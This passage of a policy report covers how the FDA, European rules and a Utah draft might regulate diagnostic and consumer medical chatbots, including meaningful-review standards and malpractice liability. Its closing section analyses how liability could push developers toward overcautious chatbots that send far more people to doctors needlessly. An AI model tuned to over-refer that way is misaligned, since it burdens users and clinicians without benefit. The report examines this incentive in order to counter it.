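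Regulation can put stricter requirements on the more predictable product. In Europe, a flowchart that a small company sells for diagnosing stomach pain may need an outside assessment, while a general chatbot that generates its questions about the same pain as it goes may not.

#### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA is considering new rules for devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text or images. On 18 August, it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess these devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper doesn't impose any duties.

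The FDA's proposed framework for generative AI medical devices would judge a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby whose members include AI developers, supports this approach. Its comments describe a range from tools that give patients information to systems that can start clinical orders.

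Consumer chatbots are hard to place on that range. When a chatbot suggests stopping a medicine, the user can do so at once, with no clinician to catch a mistake, yet the chatbot may seem to have little independence because it hasn't ordered anything. A hospital system that drafts an order for a doctor's approval may be safer, even though it is closer to prescribing.

The Chamber also asks the FDA not to extend the term "device" to software outside the legal definition. If the FDA agrees, even strict new rules might not cover general chatbots.

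Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA received hundreds of comments from patients, clinicians and companies. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety of their products, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. That argument is especially strong for a chatbot people use at home, since their doctor neither chose it nor saw its answer.

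Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. US states license doctors, so a chatbot that diagnoses and prescribes could fall between federal device law and state medical law.

### Utah's draft on liability

On 24 November 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Representative Dave Shallenberger published draft state rules on such systems for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the text, which the office calls "not set in stone".

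The draft divides clinical AI into three classes:

| Class | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides |
| Directive | Carries out a clinical action under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews it |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review |

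For a review to be meaningful, a licensed provider must evaluate each output for the specific person before that person receives it, and must be able to change or reject it. Checking only a sample of outputs, checking them afterwards or confirming only that the system ran doesn't count. Nor does a review by someone who has too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge them. Releasing outputs unless a clinician stops them is also insufficient.

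By that standard, the physicians who watched AMIE did not provide meaningful review. They could interrupt a conversation, but patients received AMIE's messages without a physician's approval. The draft would therefore require more than the Boston study's close supervision for a system to count as reviewed.

Directive and autonomous systems could operate in Utah only under a temporary agreement with the state. Such agreements adjust how an existing rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions, already has one. Under the draft, no agreement could waive malpractice liability.

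The liability rules depend on whether there is a clinician between the system and the patient. A clinician who acts on a wrong AI output would be presumed to have met the standard of care if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could overturn that presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have noticed the error. The presumption wouldn't protect the hospital or the developer.

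Anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician's review would face malpractice claims as a healthcare provider does. This includes the developer and anyone else who can in practice direct, constrain or disable the system. A patient could recover full damages from any one of them.

Nonalgorithmic doesn't report whether the draft covers consumer chatbots. A chatbot that tells someone at home that they have a nerve disorder seems to fit the words "diagnoses" and "without meaningful review", and its developer can disable it. But other parts of the draft would require hospitals to record who may act on each tool's output and when a clinician must review it. If legislators want the rules to apply to ChatGPT, they should say so, because otherwise a court may have to decide after someone has been hurt.

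#### How liability could affect false alarms

Fear of lawsuits can make both doctors and developers more cautious. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University study in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. That rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

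The case involved a hospital tool rather than a patient's chatbot, but a doctor could reasonably worry about ignoring a printed warning that later proves correct, and ordering a scan would be the easy way to feel protected. The last result suggests publishing a tool's false-alarm rate could give doctors some support when they decide a scan isn't needed.

Developers would face a similar incentive. A company that can owe full damages for a missed blood clot, but nothing to the people it sends to a doctor needlessly, has reason to give misses far more weight than its users do. If it treats a miss as being as bad as 500 needless visits instead of 50, the threshold for referral falls from about 2% to 0.2%. In the chest pain example, needless visits would rise from 1,130 to 3,909. Regulators could counter this by making developers report needless referrals alongside missed emergencies, so that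 a company couldn't improve its safety record by sending almost everyone to a doctor.
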